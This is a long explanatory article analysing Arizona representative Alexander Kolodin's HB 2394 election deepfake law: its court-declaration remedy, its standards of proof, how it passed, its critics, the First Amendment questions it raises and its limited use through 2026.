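# Alexander Kolodin on election deepfakes and free speech

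## Who is Alexander Kolodin, and what does his deepfake law do?

Alexander Kolodin is a Republican lawyer and Arizona state representative who wrote HB 2394, a 2024 state law on election deepfakes. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Under HB 2394, a candidate who finds a deepfake of themselves can get a court ruling within days that it is not really them. The law does not let the candidate have the deepfake taken down or collect damages, and it sets no criminal penalty for the person who made it. Most other states that passed election deepfake laws in the same period went further, requiring labels or banning the deepfakes outright.

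Kolodin, who represents Scottsdale, had a career in election litigation before he entered the Arizona House in January 2023. After the 2020 presidential election he represented plaintiffs who challenged Arizona's results, including those in the federal "Kraken" suit, which a judge dismissed for lack of reliable evidence. In December 2023 a discipline committee admonished him, with his agreement, over three suits about the 2020 election and another against a Democratic legislator. It also imposed eighteen months' probation, five ethics courses and about $2,700 in costs (Arizona Supreme Court, *Final Judgment and Order*, 2023). Kolodin said he had settled to protect the other lawyers in his office. In 2026 he won the Republican nomination for secretary of state, the office that oversees Arizona's elections, but lost in November to the Democratic incumbent, Adrian Fontes. With 83% of the expected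 vote in, Kolodin had about 44% and Fontes nearly 55% (Hupka, *Democrat elected to oversee 2028 election in Arizona*, 2026).

### Declarations and injunctions

Declaratory relief is a court ruling that states what is true, or what a person's rights are, without ordering anyone to do anything. Arizona judges issued such rulings before 2024, typically in disputes over contracts, deeds or the meaning of a statute. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2394* (2024), a declaration has the force of a final judgment whether or not the winner could claim any other relief.

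Injunctive relief is a court order to do something or stop doing it, such as an order to take down a video. A judge can punish a person who ignores an injunction. A declaration on its own doesn't order anyone to do anything, so there is nothing to disobey.

Under HB 2394, candidates can obtain only declarations. A preliminary declaration is fast and provisional, and a permanent one comes at the end of a full case.

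### What a plaintiff has to prove

The law is now section 16-1023 of the Arizona Revised Statutes, titled *Digital impersonation of candidate or other person; relief; applicability; definitions*. Any citizen of Arizona can sue under it, as can any candidate for public or party office who will appear on an Arizona ballot, including presidential candidates. They must sue within two years of the day they learned of the fake or should have learned of it with reasonable diligence.

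The law allows lawsuits only over a "digital impersonation", which is narrower than what people usually call a deepfake. AI must have replaced or simulated a person's likeness or voice. The maker must have meant people to take the result as authentic, and reasonable viewers or listeners would have to believe that the person really said or did what it depicts. The definition excludes commentary, parody, satire, criticism and artistic expression, as well as anything the person made or agreed to. It also excludes a real clip that someone has slowed down or re-cut with ordinary editing software, even if the result is misleading.

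According to PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Used to Write Part of Arizona State Law on Deepfakes* (2024), Kolodin took the technical part of this definition from ChatGPT because he was struggling with the terminology, and he said he added the exclusions for satire and criticism himself. He said in KJZZ's *An Arizona law regulating AI was crafted with the use of AI* that several lawyers then reviewed the wording.

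The plaintiff must next prove that someone published the impersonation to at least one other person without consent. In addition, either the publisher must have failed to reasonably convey that the recording was fake or its authenticity disputed, or the fakery must not have been obvious to a reasonable person. KJZZ reported that a deepfake of a candidate remains lawful if it carries a disclosure. That should be roughly true in practice, since a clear label makes the fakery obvious. Read literally, though, the law requires only one of the two conditions, so a publisher who attached a fair label could still lose if the judge found the recording itself too convincing.

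The law limits who a plaintiff can sue. If the deepfake is a paid advertisement, the plaintiff can sue only whoever originated, ordered, placed or paid for it, not the television station that ran it. The plaintiff also cannot sue a provider of an "interactive computer service", such as a social network or video site, over material that someone else supplied.

### From filing to ruling

The case starts in the superior court, Arizona's general trial court, usually in the plaintiff's home county. The plaintiff files a complaint and a motion for preliminary declaratory relief, and must make diligent efforts to serve the publisher and give prompt notice. The publisher has a right to appear, be heard and present evidence. The judge must grant or deny the motion within two days, excluding weekends and court holidays. The two days start when the papers reach the judge assigned to the case, which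 may be later than filing.

To get the preliminary ruling, a plaintiff must prove everything described above and at least one of five further grounds:

1. The plaintiff is a candidate, and the election for that office is within 180 days of the request.
2. The fake shows the plaintiff in a sexual act, or shows their unclothed breasts, buttocks or genitals.
3. The fake shows the plaintiff committing a crime.
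4. Without the ruling, the plaintiff can reasonably expect significant personal or financial hardship, or the loss of job opportunities.
5. Without the ruling, the plaintiff's reputation will suffer irreparable harm.

Anyone on the ballot in an election season automatically meets the 180-day ground. The bill as Kolodin introduced it, the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2394* (2024), had a sixth ground, for cases where "the interests of justice" required a ruling. That ground would have let a judge act in almost any case, and legislators removed it.

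The law departs most from what one might expect in its standard of proof, which is higher for the quick, preliminary ruling than for the permanent declaration. For the preliminary ruling, the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, which the Arizona House of Representatives' legislative summary, *HB 2394*, explains as meaning that the claim is highly probable or reasonably certain. For the permanent declaration, the plaintiff needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more probable than not.

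Kolodin's original text had the lower standard for both. The Senate raised it in two steps in April 2024, first for requests made without notice to the publisher and then for every preliminary request. The result makes some sense, because a judge who has two days and may have heard from only one side has to be surer than a jury that has had time to hear both.

A judge may hear from only one side, because whoever posts a political deepfake may be anonymous or abroad. The judge can rule against a publisher who does not appear if the plaintiff has sworn to the truth of the complaint and filed a declaration explaining why reasonable diligence was not enough to serve the papers. This requirement is awkward when a publisher receives the papers and ignores them, since the plaintiff then has no failed service to explain. The judge's order must state when it was issued, why it came without notice,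 and the date and hour it expires. If the plaintiff has not served the publisher within ninety days of filing and nobody else has stepped in to defend the case, the judge must dismiss the claims against that publisher. The preliminary ruling then lapses unless the judge finds that the interests of justice require otherwise.

No judge or jury may consider the findings of fact or law from a preliminary win later in the same case or in any other case. If the publisher contests the permanent declaration, either side can have a jury, and the plaintiff has to prove the whole claim again.

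Under HB 2394, a candidate can still bring other legal claims, such as defamation, to seek damages, but cannot rely on the preliminary findings to support them. Fischer (2026), in *Joseph Chaplik sues for defamation over dark-money PAC's attack ads*, reported that Joseph Chaplik, the Republican who co-sponsored the bill, later sued a political action committee for defamation while running for Congress. Chaplik said the committee's advertisements misstated his voting record and broke Arizona's laws on AI images.

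### When a court can order removal or damages

A court can order a takedown or award damages only if the plaintiff meets every condition in subsection I of the statute. The fake must show the plaintiff naked or in a sexual act. It must also appeal to "prurient interests", the legal phrase for a shameful or morbid interest in sex, and offend local community standards. The bill Kolodin introduced included neither of those last two tests.

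The plaintiff must not have been a public figure when the claim arose, not even a "limited" one, meaning someone publicly known only in connection with a particular controversy. This effectively rules out candidates too.

The remaining condition is that the publisher either knew at the time of publication that the material was a digital impersonation, or found out later and did not take reasonable corrective action within 21 days. Corrective action includes removing the fake and telling the same audience that it was fake. The plaintiff must prove all of this by clear and convincing evidence.

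Some press accounts overstated these remedies. When Governor Katie Hobbs signed the bill, This Is Tucson reported that people outside politics could seek removal and damages over fakes that showed them committing a crime, or that threatened their finances or reputation. Under the statute, those are grounds for a preliminary declaration, but not for removal or damages. KJZZ wrongly reported that candidates could get "injunctive relief", an understandable mistake because the bill's title included those words.

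### The Thailand video

Kolodin has explained the law using his own example of a fake video that appears to show a candidate having sex with a prostitute in Thailand. Suppose an anonymous account posts it two weeks before the election.

The campaign files a complaint and a motion for preliminary declaratory relief in the candidate's home county. The candidate swears that the complaint is true. The defendant is whoever posted the video, since the campaign cannot sue the platform that hosts it. Nobody knows who runs the account, so the campaign adds a declaration describing its efforts to find and serve that person. The candidate can seek a fast ruling because the election is well under 180 days away, and the video's sexual content would be another ground.

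Kolodin suggests that campaign workers swear the candidate was not in Thailand, and he thinks that might be enough. Their testimony would be good evidence that the event never happened, but the statute also requires proof that AI produced the video and that its maker meant to deceive. An alibi supports those points only indirectly, since it would also fit a video of a lookalike actor in a hotel room. Still, a judge who sees the candidate's exact face and voice on someone who cannot be the candidate may well infer both the use of AI and the intent to deceive.

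Other fakes would be harder to disprove. If the video showed the candidate saying something vile in their own campaign office, nobody could swear that the candidate had been elsewhere. Kolodin accepts that some cases would need a technical expert, and that a presidential campaign might have one on staff while smaller campaigns would not. He told This Is Tucson that "we've made it not so easy to do" in order to protect the First Amendment.

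If the evidence persuades the judge, the candidate gets an order within two court days declaring the video a digital impersonation. The campaign can quote the order in advertisements, send it to reporters and show it to voters. The judge cannot order the account holder to delete the video or award the candidate any money, and has no power over the platform under this law. The video's sexual content doesn't change these limits because the candidate is a public figure. A private citizen shown in such a video could ask for removal and damages if the other tests of subsection I were met.

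Timing could still make the candidate's court win less useful. If the papers reach the judge on the Friday before a Tuesday election, the two court days run out on election day. If the campaign never serves the account holder, the declaration will normally lapse after ninety days, though voting will be over by then.

### How the bill passed

Hardly anyone in the legislature voted against the bill. Kolodin introduced it on 22 January 2024, and the House passed it 55–0 a month later, according to LegiScan's *AZ HB2394* (2024). The only recorded votes against it came in the Senate Elections Committee, which approved it 5–2 in March. The full Senate passed an amended version 29–0 on 1 May, the House accepted the changes 57–0 on 15 May, and Hobbs, a Democrat, signed it on 21 May.

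The bill had an emergency clause, which needed at least 40 votes in the House and let the law take effect without the usual wait. Legislators also included a fourteen-day delay after signature, so the law applied from 4 June, in time for most of that year's campaign. About a week after signing it, Hobbs signed Senator Frank Carroll's separate measure, the Arizona State Senate's *Senate Bill 1359* (2024), which requires labels on deceptive deepfakes of candidates in the ninety days before an election.

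## Why did he choose a court declaration over removal or punishment?

Kolodin wrote HB 2394 because he feared that a convincing fake could swing an election or set off violence. He told the Arizona Daily Star in January 2024 that a deepfake released shortly before a vote "could really cause a lot of disruption". At a House committee hearing soon afterwards, he said he expected people, organisations and even foreign countries to make fakes on both sides of that year's presidential race, Arizona Sonora News reported.

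Kolodin's example of a deepfake that could lead to violence was a fake video of President Biden announcing a military draft because of the war in Ukraine. According to KJZZ, people had shared it about 2.5 million times by mid-April 2024. Kolodin thought it was a poor fake that had still fooled some people. He told KJZZ that if it had been slightly better, there would have been "blood in the streets" and he would have grabbed his own rifle. KJZZ and Howard Fischer's *Arizona Gov. Hobbs signs law against 'deep fakes'* both dated the video to April 2024, but it was probably an older fake recirculating, since a video of Biden announcing a draft over Ukraine had already spread online in early 2023.

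This is an odd example for a law like HB 2394. If a video could send people to their gun cabinets within hours, a ruling two court days later would come too late, and the White House could deny the video in minutes. The law fits the election scenario better, because voters may not believe a candidate's own denial.

Kolodin also had a more personal reason to worry. Before the 2024 session, he was listening to an *Economist* podcast when the host revealed that an AI copy of his voice had narrated the last story. Kolodin, a regular listener, hadn't noticed. If he couldn't detect a copy of a voice he knew well, most voters would have little chance of detecting a fake of a candidate they hear a few times a year.

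### The practical case for a declaration

Kolodin mainly argues that a court order gives the candidate something to show reporters and voters. In January 2024, Dorman quoted him in *AZ lawmaker proposes how candidates deal with deepfakes*, speaking as a candidate, "Hey, media, look, we have a court order." He told the House committee that even a provisional "piece of paper from a court" would help, because it would show that a judge had examined the evidence.

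This is probably his best argument. Candidates have a motive to deny embarrassing recordings whether or not they are genuine, so a denial alone is weak evidence. Reporters can also get it wrong. The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake — then the evidence fell apart* (2026) covers a supposed deepfake of a local candidate that a prominent Oregon news outlet had put in a headline. A judge who demands sworn evidence should catch some claims like that. But going to court can backfire on an honest candidate. If the judge refuses the declaration, it means only that the proof fell short, but an opponent will tell voters that a court wouldn't call the video fake.

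At the same hearing, Kolodin argued that deletion would do little for public figures because deepfakes of them stay online forever. He is right that no court can remove every copy, but a removal order can still help, especially when most of a fake's audience saw it through one prominent account. The Arizona Capitol Times' *Few protections for elected officials targeted by deepfakes* (2025) described a six-second fake of Governor Hobbs that passed 10,000 views because state senator Wendy Rogers reposted it. HB 2394 itself lets some private citizens seek removal of sexual fakes, which also survive in copies, so its drafters evidently thought partial removal was worthwhile.

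A declaration also means Arizona's courts don't have to enforce orders against publishers in other states. "The court doesn't have to enforce any order outside the state of Arizona," Kolodin told the Arizona Daily Star in January 2024, and he made the same point when Hobbs signed the bill that May. This helps when the publisher is an anonymous account or a foreign government, but it isn't a reason to rule out removal orders when the publisher lives in Phoenix. Legislators could have allowed removal orders where a court had the power to enforce them and relied on declarations everywhere else.

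In both interviews Kolodin said he did not want judges to be able to take anything down when they have only two days to decide a case. First Amendment lawyers tend to share that caution. Gregg Leslie, who directs Arizona State University's First Amendment Clinic, told Fischer of the *Phoenix New Times* in 2026 that court orders against future speech "should be very rare". But the two-day deadline justifies only the limits on the preliminary ruling. A candidate who wins a permanent declaration has gone through a full case, perhaps before a jury, and still can't get removal or damages under HB 2394, so Kolodin has to rely on his other reasons for that restriction.

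His most general reason was his approach to lawmaking. He said in January and again in May 2024 that legislators should first find "the mildest possible way" to address a problem. If that worked, they would not need to do more, and if it didn't, "the Legislature can reassess". He hoped other states would use HB 2394 as a model.

Starting small makes sense when legislators know little about a problem and a mistake could suppress lawful speech. But somebody has to check the results, and the statute sets no review date and doesn't require anyone to report how courts use it. Waiting for the law to fail before strengthening it is also risky, because the first convincing fake could decide a close race and legislators can't rerun the election.

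### The problem of proof

The remedy is mild, but Kolodin made it hard to get. In Howard Fischer's paraphrase, Kolodin accepted that campaigns without technical experts on staff "may be out of luck".

Requiring strong evidence is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. If a declaration silences nobody, it is not obvious why a candidate should need so much proof to get one. The best answer is that a judge might wrongly declare a genuine recording fake. A dishonest candidate could then spend the last days of a campaign citing the ruling to deny a true story, and a high standard of proof makes that less likely.

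The burden falls mostly on small campaigns. A presidential candidate can deny a fake on national news and afford to hire an expert. A school board candidate has neither advantage, and so would gain the most from a court declaration but is among the least likely to obtain one.

### Paul Coble's objections

Paul Coble, who chairs the intellectual property and AI department at the Arizona firm Rose Law Group, wrote in May 2024 that the law would not work as intended. His article, *Arizona's new deepfake law is well-Intentioned, but fatally flawed*, described several gaps, some of which are smaller than he suggested.

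His central complaint was that most victims get no real relief, because a declaration doesn't stop the publisher. He added that the ruling wouldn't help in a later lawsuit either, because the statute removes estoppel, the rule that stops a losing party from fighting the same issue again. Coble made the same criticism in *Six things you need to know about Arizona's new anti-deepfake law*.

Kolodin is right about the remedies, but he goes too far on estoppel. The Arizona Legislature's *16-1023. Digital impersonation of candidate or other person; relief; applicability; definitions* discards only the findings behind a preliminary ruling. A permanent declaration should keep the usual force of a final judgment, so a candidate who won one could try to use it in a defamation case. That would come too late for the election, but it could still matter for damages.

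Coble also assumed that the law was meant to prohibit deepfakes of candidates. Kolodin was trying to give candidates a way to answer them, so he deliberately left out a removal order and defended that choice. Whether it was wise is a fair question.

The next gap is the 21-day correction period for sexual fakes of private citizens. Coble called this "an inexcusable lifetime" online and pointed out that a judge gets only two days to rule. The delay is serious for the people it affects, but anyone who knowingly posts a deepfake gets no grace period, and the rule doesn't apply to deepfakes of candidates.

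Coble also argued that a publisher could escape the law forever by labelling a fake as disputed. Kolodin seems to have understood his bill in much the same way, since he told the House committee that it covered only fakes that lacked a disclosure and would not be obvious to the average person. But under a literal reading of the enacted wording, a label may not protect the publisher of a very convincing fake. No court has settled which reading is right, and a judge could favour the publisher because the statute also contains an instruction to interpret it narrowly in favour of open debate.

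The last gap is the rule that shields outlets from lawsuits over paid advertisements. Coble worried that someone could pay in advance for an advertisement containing a deepfake, and the outlet could keep running it. This changes little for a candidate, who can still sue the buyer and get the same declaration, and who could not have forced the outlet to stop anyway. A private citizen shown in a sexual fake loses more, because they might otherwise have obtained an order against the outlet.

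### Does the ruling reach voters in time?

"The important thing is simply that voters know the truth," Kolodin told the Arizona Capitol Times in October 2025. For HB 2394 to achieve that, the ruling has to reach the people who saw the fake, and the statute leaves publicizing it to the candidate. It does not require the publisher to attach the ruling to the video or the platform to notify viewers.

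The same statute has a better mechanism, but only for sexual fakes of private citizens. For those, corrective action includes telling the audience that saw the fake about it. Kolodin could have required a similar correction for fakes of candidates without requiring removal, although a court might well object to forcing a publisher to speak.

A ruling may also come too late. If a fake appears in the last days of a campaign, the court may not rule until election day. Many Arizonans vote by mail well before then and can't take back a ballot once they've returned it.

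Chris McIsaac of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told the Capitol Times that campaigns should treat deepfakes mainly as a communications problem, because a reply on social media is faster than any court. His advice fits Kolodin's preference for letting voters hear the truth and decide. It also reduces the court's role to confirming, days later, what the candidate has already said. A ruling could still help when a fake appears months before the vote, or when reporters are unsure whether to believe the denial, but it is unlikely to help much in the last few days of a campaign.

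### The law's record since 2024

According to Kolodin, nobody needed to enforce HB 2394 in the 2024 election. That is weak evidence that the law works. Michael Moore, the chief information security officer at the Arizona Secretary of State's Office, told the Capitol Times that the state saw only a few relatively unsophisticated deepfakes that year, so there was little occasion to use the law.

The fake video of Hobbs appeared in October 2025, when she was already seeking re-election. The Capitol Times reported that it did not violate either of Arizona's two deepfake laws, but Hobbs had some options under HB 2394. She could not have used the quickest route to a preliminary ruling, because the next election for governor was more than 180 days away. She could still have tried to show that the video would irreparably harm her reputation, or asked for a permanent declaration, which has no such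 time limit.

When asked about further regulation that month, Kolodin said, "We've tried the light touch, now let's see how things develop". He did not think every problem called for legislation. He suggested that anyone who saw a deepfake of him should get in touch and ask whether it was real. Senate Minority Leader Priya Sundareshan, a Democrat, doubted that the 2024 laws would deter anyone. Her own deepfake bill had never received a hearing, which suggests that the legislature was in no hurry to carry out the reassessment Kolodin had promised.

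Kolodin cast one other relevant vote in 2025, on HB 2678, a bill against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. He was among 18 House members who initially voted no, the *Phoenix New Times* reported. Chaplik, who also voted no, later said the early wording was defective and overbroad, and he supported the final version. Kolodin's reasons are unclear, so the vote is weak evidence of his views on election deepfakes.

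Politicians were using AI images freely by the spring of 2026. The Arizona Capitol Times' *Arizona candidates turn to AI to generate campaign content* (2026) described two posts by Senator Mark Finchem, one showing Secretary of State Adrian Fontes in handcuffs and the other before an angry judge. Only one had a clear AI label. Finchem also posted a cartoonish image of Stephen Richer, a former county recorder, who responded by making it his profile picture. The newspaper wrote that the targets of such images had little legal recourse. It described the remedy under Kolodin's law in the same terms as before, so legislators had evidently not strengthened it by then.

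Chaplik, the bill's co-sponsor, filed the first known lawsuit to cite HB 2394. On 9 July 2026, twelve days before his congressional primary, he sued Conservatives for Effective Government, a Virginia-based political action committee. The committee had put up signs that showed an AI-generated Chaplik in a "Worker Power" T-shirt and carried no AI label. He relied on HB 2394 and SB 1359, and also claimed defamation. Neither the *Phoenix New Times* nor Leslie could find an earlier case citing either law.

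Chaplik asked for damages and for an order to stop the advertisements, neither of which a candidate can get under HB 2394. Less than a week before the primary, the court had not held or scheduled a hearing. Chaplik probably had not filed a motion for the two-day declaration, because the judge should have ruled on it by then. This is one case, and Leslie thought such lawsuits might be as much about publicity as about winning. Still, a legislator who had backed the law wanted the remedies it leaves out, which counts against Kolodin's approach.

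Another chance to use it came that September. Two activists from the conservative group Turning Point posted AI images of someone who closely resembled Lorena Austin, a Democratic state representative from Mesa, posing with Spanish-language signs supporting Andy Biggs, the Republican candidate for governor. Austin called the images fake (Rummel and Barchenger, *Arizona Democratic lawmaker*), used AI detection tools to back this up, and threatened to sue Turning Point's political action committee for misusing Austin's identity (Gomez, 2026, *La letra pequeña detrás de “Demócratas por Biggs”*). The activists deleted the posts. The Secretary of State's Office also received complaints, but those were about the signs (Beck, 2026, *Complaints filed against Turning Point's 'Democrats for Biggs' campaign signs*).

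Austin had a plausible case under HB 2394, since the images appeared to show a real politician endorsing an opponent. News searches up to early December 2026 found no report that Austin filed one, and no ruling under the law in Chaplik's case or any other. Local court filings often go unreported, so the searches may have missed a case.

The Austin dispute gives Kolodin some support, because a quick denial got into the news without a judge's help. It gives his law less support. HB 2394 would not have let a public figure collect damages, so Austin's threat mattered only if another law offered more than a declaration.

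Kolodin said in 2024 that legislators should do more if the mild approach proved insufficient. He has never said what would count as insufficient, and the lack of cases doesn't show whether the approach has worked. Candidates may not have needed the law, or they may have decided that a declaration was not worth the trouble of proving a fake in court. The first explanation was reasonable in 2024, but the second looks more likely after the fakes of 2025 and 2026 and a lawsuit in which the bill's own co-sponsor asked for more than a declaration.

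## How does he reconcile the law with free speech?

Kolodin calls himself a "First Amendment absolutist", Arizona Sonora News reported after his bill's first hearing. Strictly speaking, an absolutist thinks the government may never restrict speech, a position the Supreme Court has never adopted. Kolodin doesn't go that far. His law lets some private citizens have sexual deepfakes taken down, and he thinks a court may step in when someone passes off a recording as another person's words.

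In a May 2024 *Guardian* interview quoted by PetaPixel, Kolodin said deepfakes "have a legitimate role to play in our political discourse". He told the House committee that people could use them for parody, satire and art. He told the *Guardian* that he distrusts stricter laws because when politicians regulate speech, "you kind of have the fox guarding the hen house", and they will decide that "anything that makes me look silly is a crime".

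That worry is reasonable, because legislators who write election deepfake laws are usually candidates themselves and gain from any rule that makes it riskier to mock candidates. But the same is true of HB 2394, which gives candidates an easier route to a fast ruling in an election season than other citizens get. Its weak remedy limits the abuse, since an offended incumbent can ask a judge to call a video fake but can't have it deleted or its maker fined.

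Being sued is a burden even when the candidate can't win damages. Someone who posts a joke about a candidate may have less than two court days to find a lawyer. The statute also bars a candidate from recovering court costs if nobody contests the case, which implies that a publisher who contests it and loses may have to pay them. An amateur satirist might sensibly delete the joke instead. A free-speech absolutist ought to care about that, and there is no sign that Kolodin has addressed it.

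### Deepfakes as forged signatures

Kolodin argues that a court can rule on a deepfake because whoever makes one is impersonating another person. "False speech is absolutely First Amendment protected," he said in an exchange with Marilyn Rodriguez, a lobbyist for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Arizona, but he compared making a deepfake to forging his signature on a loan document. Fischer reported the exchange in *Arizona lawmakers want truth in advertising*.

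Arizona Sonora News described Kolodin's concern as slander "disguised as self-confession". When a rival says that a candidate takes bribes, voters know the claim comes from a rival and can discount it. They don't have that reason to doubt a fake recording of the candidate admitting to taking bribes, because they think they are hearing the candidate. On this view, a court can deal with the impersonation without policing what people say about candidates in their own voices.

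The wording of HB 2394 fits this theory fairly well. A candidate can sue over a fake endorsement as well as a fake confession, because the definition of digital impersonation doesn't require the fake to be unflattering. SB 1359, Carroll's labelling law, applies only when the maker intends to injure the candidate's reputation, a requirement that has less to do with impersonation.

The analogy is weaker on harm. Someone who forges a loan document gets money from the lender and leaves the victim with an apparent debt, while someone who fakes a candidate's voice is usually trying to win votes. American courts are far more reluctant to let governments police attempts to win votes than attempts to get money.

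### The ACLU's reply

Rodriguez thought the use of new technology to create speech made no legal difference. "Speech cannot be censored simply because it is misleading," she told legislators. In her view, they could restrict it only if it fell into an established category such as fraud, harassment, extortion or a true threat. She accepted that the state could also act against people who intentionally mislead voters about how to vote, but not against those who mislead them about candidates.

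She conceded that impersonation "is an issue" in reply to the loan example, but she wanted guardrails. She pointed out that Arizona already had a criminal impersonation law, which required an intent to defraud. The ACLU supported SB 1078, a bill by Senator John Kavanagh that would have extended that law to anyone who used a computer-generated recording, image or video of another person with intent to defraud or harass.

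Kolodin and Rodriguez agreed that some impersonation could be unlawful, but disagreed about how much the state should have to prove. Rodriguez wanted proof that the impersonator meant to cheat or harass someone, whereas HB 2394 requires only that the maker meant people to believe the recording.

Her objection is stronger against a ban or a fine than against a declaration, which doesn't censor anything. Fischer reported the exchange in an article about SB 1359, which carries fines, but the legislators may have been discussing a different bill. Fischer says Carroll testified before the House Judiciary Committee, and LegiScan's *AZ SB1359* (2024) has no record of the bill going there. Carroll had another bill before that committee, SB 1336, on sexual deepfakes. Kolodin's point about impersonation would apply to any of these measures.

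Rodriguez asked for similar guardrails a year later. She said another bill on sexual deepfakes would violate the First Amendment "without some sort of protection" for parody, art and political speech, the Arizona Capitol Times (2025) reported. HB 2394 already had exclusions of that kind.

### What *Alvarez* decided

The leading Supreme Court case on lying is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely said at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act made that lie a crime, and the Court struck the act down by six votes to three.

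Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the six, said a statement doesn't lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. Governments can still punish lies that do some further harm, as in fraud, perjury and defamation. Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan agreed that the act was invalid but used a less demanding test, so no majority settled how strictly courts should review laws against lying.

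Kolodin's argument about impersonation is compatible with the case, but the Court did not endorse it. Kennedy accepted laws against impersonating government officers. Breyer said such laws usually target acts of impersonation rather than mere speech, and may require proof that the deception changed what somebody did. Kolodin could argue that a deepfake is also an act of impersonation, and that it changes how people vote. But neither opinion dealt with faking a candidate's voice, and Breyer warned that prosecuting political lies is especially dangerous because the prosecution could itself change an election's result.

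Most free-speech specialists doubt that states have much room to regulate election deepfakes. In *The Right to Lie with AI?*, Stewart and Littau (2026) concluded that *Alvarez* strongly protects false political speech, and that this protection "may thwart most legislative efforts beyond mandatory disclaimers" (quoted in First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?*). The free-speech group FIRE argues that election deepfake laws restrict speech because of its content and so face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. To pass it, a law must be narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts no more speech than its purpose requires. Kolodin used the phrase "narrowly tailored" about his bill at the House hearing.

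Representative Justin Heap, a Republican from Mesa, hoped that someone would challenge Arizona's rules so that the Supreme Court could reconsider. Fischer reported that Heap cited a 2002 precedent on false speech, though he may have meant *Alvarez*. A later ruling gives him little encouragement. In September 2026, a federal judge found that Montana's restrictions on AI-generated political speech probably violate the First Amendment (Ibrahim, 2026, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*).

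*Alvarez* supports Kolodin most strongly on the choice of remedy. Kennedy preferred counter-speech, or answering false speech with true speech, and suggested that the government could publish a database of medal winners so anyone could check a claim to a medal. A declaration similarly gives the candidate an official finding to use in what Kolodin, speaking to the *Guardian*, called "counternarrative messaging".

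Unlike a database, though, a declaration comes from a lawsuit against a particular speaker and includes a finding that somebody made the recording to deceive. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's laws against false campaign statements, under which a state panel made quick preliminary findings before elections. The court was concerned, among other things, that people could time their complaints to disrupt an opponent's campaign. Ohio's laws were much harsher than Kolodin's, since they covered ordinary lies and carried criminal penalties. But HB 2394 also depends on a fast official finding shortly before a vote, so it may have constitutional problems even without penalties.

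### Would the forgery analogy justify penalties?

If a deepfake is like a forged signature, the state should be able to punish its maker as it punishes forgers. Kolodin's argument therefore supports a tougher law than the one he wrote. He can consistently say that the state has this power but should be slow to use it, which fits his preference for starting with a mild remedy. In that case, his reason for ruling out penalties for a proven, deliberate impersonation would be caution rather than the First Amendment.

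His votes suggest he doesn't object to penalties in principle. He was one of 56 House members who voted for SB 1359 on 1 May 2024, with none against, according to FastDemocracy's *election communications; deepfakes; prohibition* (2024). An earlier version would have made it a misdemeanor to leave off the label, according to a bill summary in the Arizona House of Representatives' *SB 1359*. By the time Kolodin voted, the penalty was a civil fine starting at $10 a day. A strict free speech absolutist would still have voted no, though a unanimous vote reveals little about any one member's reasons.

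SB 1078 is better evidence, because Kolodin worked on it. FastDemocracy's *fraudulent voice recordings* (2024) lists his as the only House amendment, so he was probably responsible for the House changes described in the Arizona State Senate's *Amended Fact Sheet for S.B. 1078* (2024). The changes protected parody, art and criticism, and defined "defraud" as deceiving another person to gain a benefit. They also reduced older forms of criminal impersonation from a felony to a misdemeanor, but computer-generated impersonation stayed a felony, with a presumptive prison sentence of eighteen months for a first offence. Kolodin voted for the amended bill on 15 May 2024, the day the House gave HB 2394 its final approval.

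The legislators debating SB 1078 were thinking about scams. According to Courthouse News' *Arizona House votes to regulate deepfakes*, Representative David Cook told the House about a mother who received a call with a fake recording of her daughter saying she had been kidnapped, followed by a demand for money. But the wording of the Arizona Legislature's *Senate Bill 1078* (2024) was broader. A campaign that faked an opponent's voice to win votes would arguably have been deceiving people "to gain a benefit". A humiliating fake of a candidate might have counted as harassment, and the parody exception might not have protected it, since it said only that parody was "not fraudulent".

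Kolodin may not have read the bill that way, and it never became law in that form. It stalled after the House passed it and returned it to the Senate. In 2025, legislators enacted a narrower version, the Arizona House of Representatives' *SB 1295*, which covers intent to defraud but not intent to harass.

He also voted for SB 1336, which Hobbs vetoed and which would have made it a felony to spread sexual deepfakes without consent. Courthouse News reported that all 17 House votes against the bill came from Democrats, some of whom were responding to the ACLU's concerns about free expression. Kolodin was less protective of speech than the ACLU, at least on that bill.

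### Do judges have to decide what is satire?

Kolodin said in January 2024 that his approach spares judges from deciding whether a fake is satire, according to the Arizona Daily Star. Fischer reported the same claim when Hobbs signed the bill in May.

The enacted law, as published by the Arizona Legislature, excludes satire, commentary and criticism from its definition of a digital impersonation, and the plaintiff has to prove that the video meets that definition. If the publisher says the video was satire, the judge has to decide whether it was, and has two court days to do so for a preliminary ruling.

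Kolodin may have meant that a judge's mistake would do less damage. If a judge wrongly rules that satire is a digital impersonation, the video stays up and viewers can make up their own minds. That is an advantage over a removal order, but the judge still has to decide what counts as satire.

Most satire won't raise the problem, because the law covers only fakes that reasonable people would believe. It wouldn't cover a video of the governor riding a dinosaur, for example. Realistic satire is harder. Suppose a comedian releases an unlabelled recording in which a perfect copy of a candidate's voice tells donors that voters are idiots. Some listeners believe it, and the comedian says that fooling them was the joke.

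"Criticism" and "commentary" are even harder to apply, since almost every hostile deepfake criticises its target. If judges read those words broadly, the law will cover hardly any attacks on candidates, but if they read them narrowly, they will have to decide which attacks make enough of a point to deserve protection. Kolodin wanted to keep judges from making that kind of decision.

Other parts of the statute favour the speaker, including the need to prove an intent to deceive and the high standard of proof for a preliminary ruling. The law must also be interpreted narrowly, which protects artistic expression and open debate. A comedian known for this sort of sketch should usually win. An anonymous satirist who stays out of court is in more danger, because the judge will hear only the candidate's side.

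The intent requirement also leaves a gap, because it concerns why someone made the fake, not how someone else later used it. If a comedian posts a clearly labelled parody of a candidate, and a rival campaign cuts off the label and circulates the clip as real, the candidate may have no claim because the comedian never meant to deceive anyone. Voters would still be seeing the kind of deception Kolodin worries about. A judge could treat the trimmed clip as a new creation, but the statute doesn't require that.

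### The word "either"

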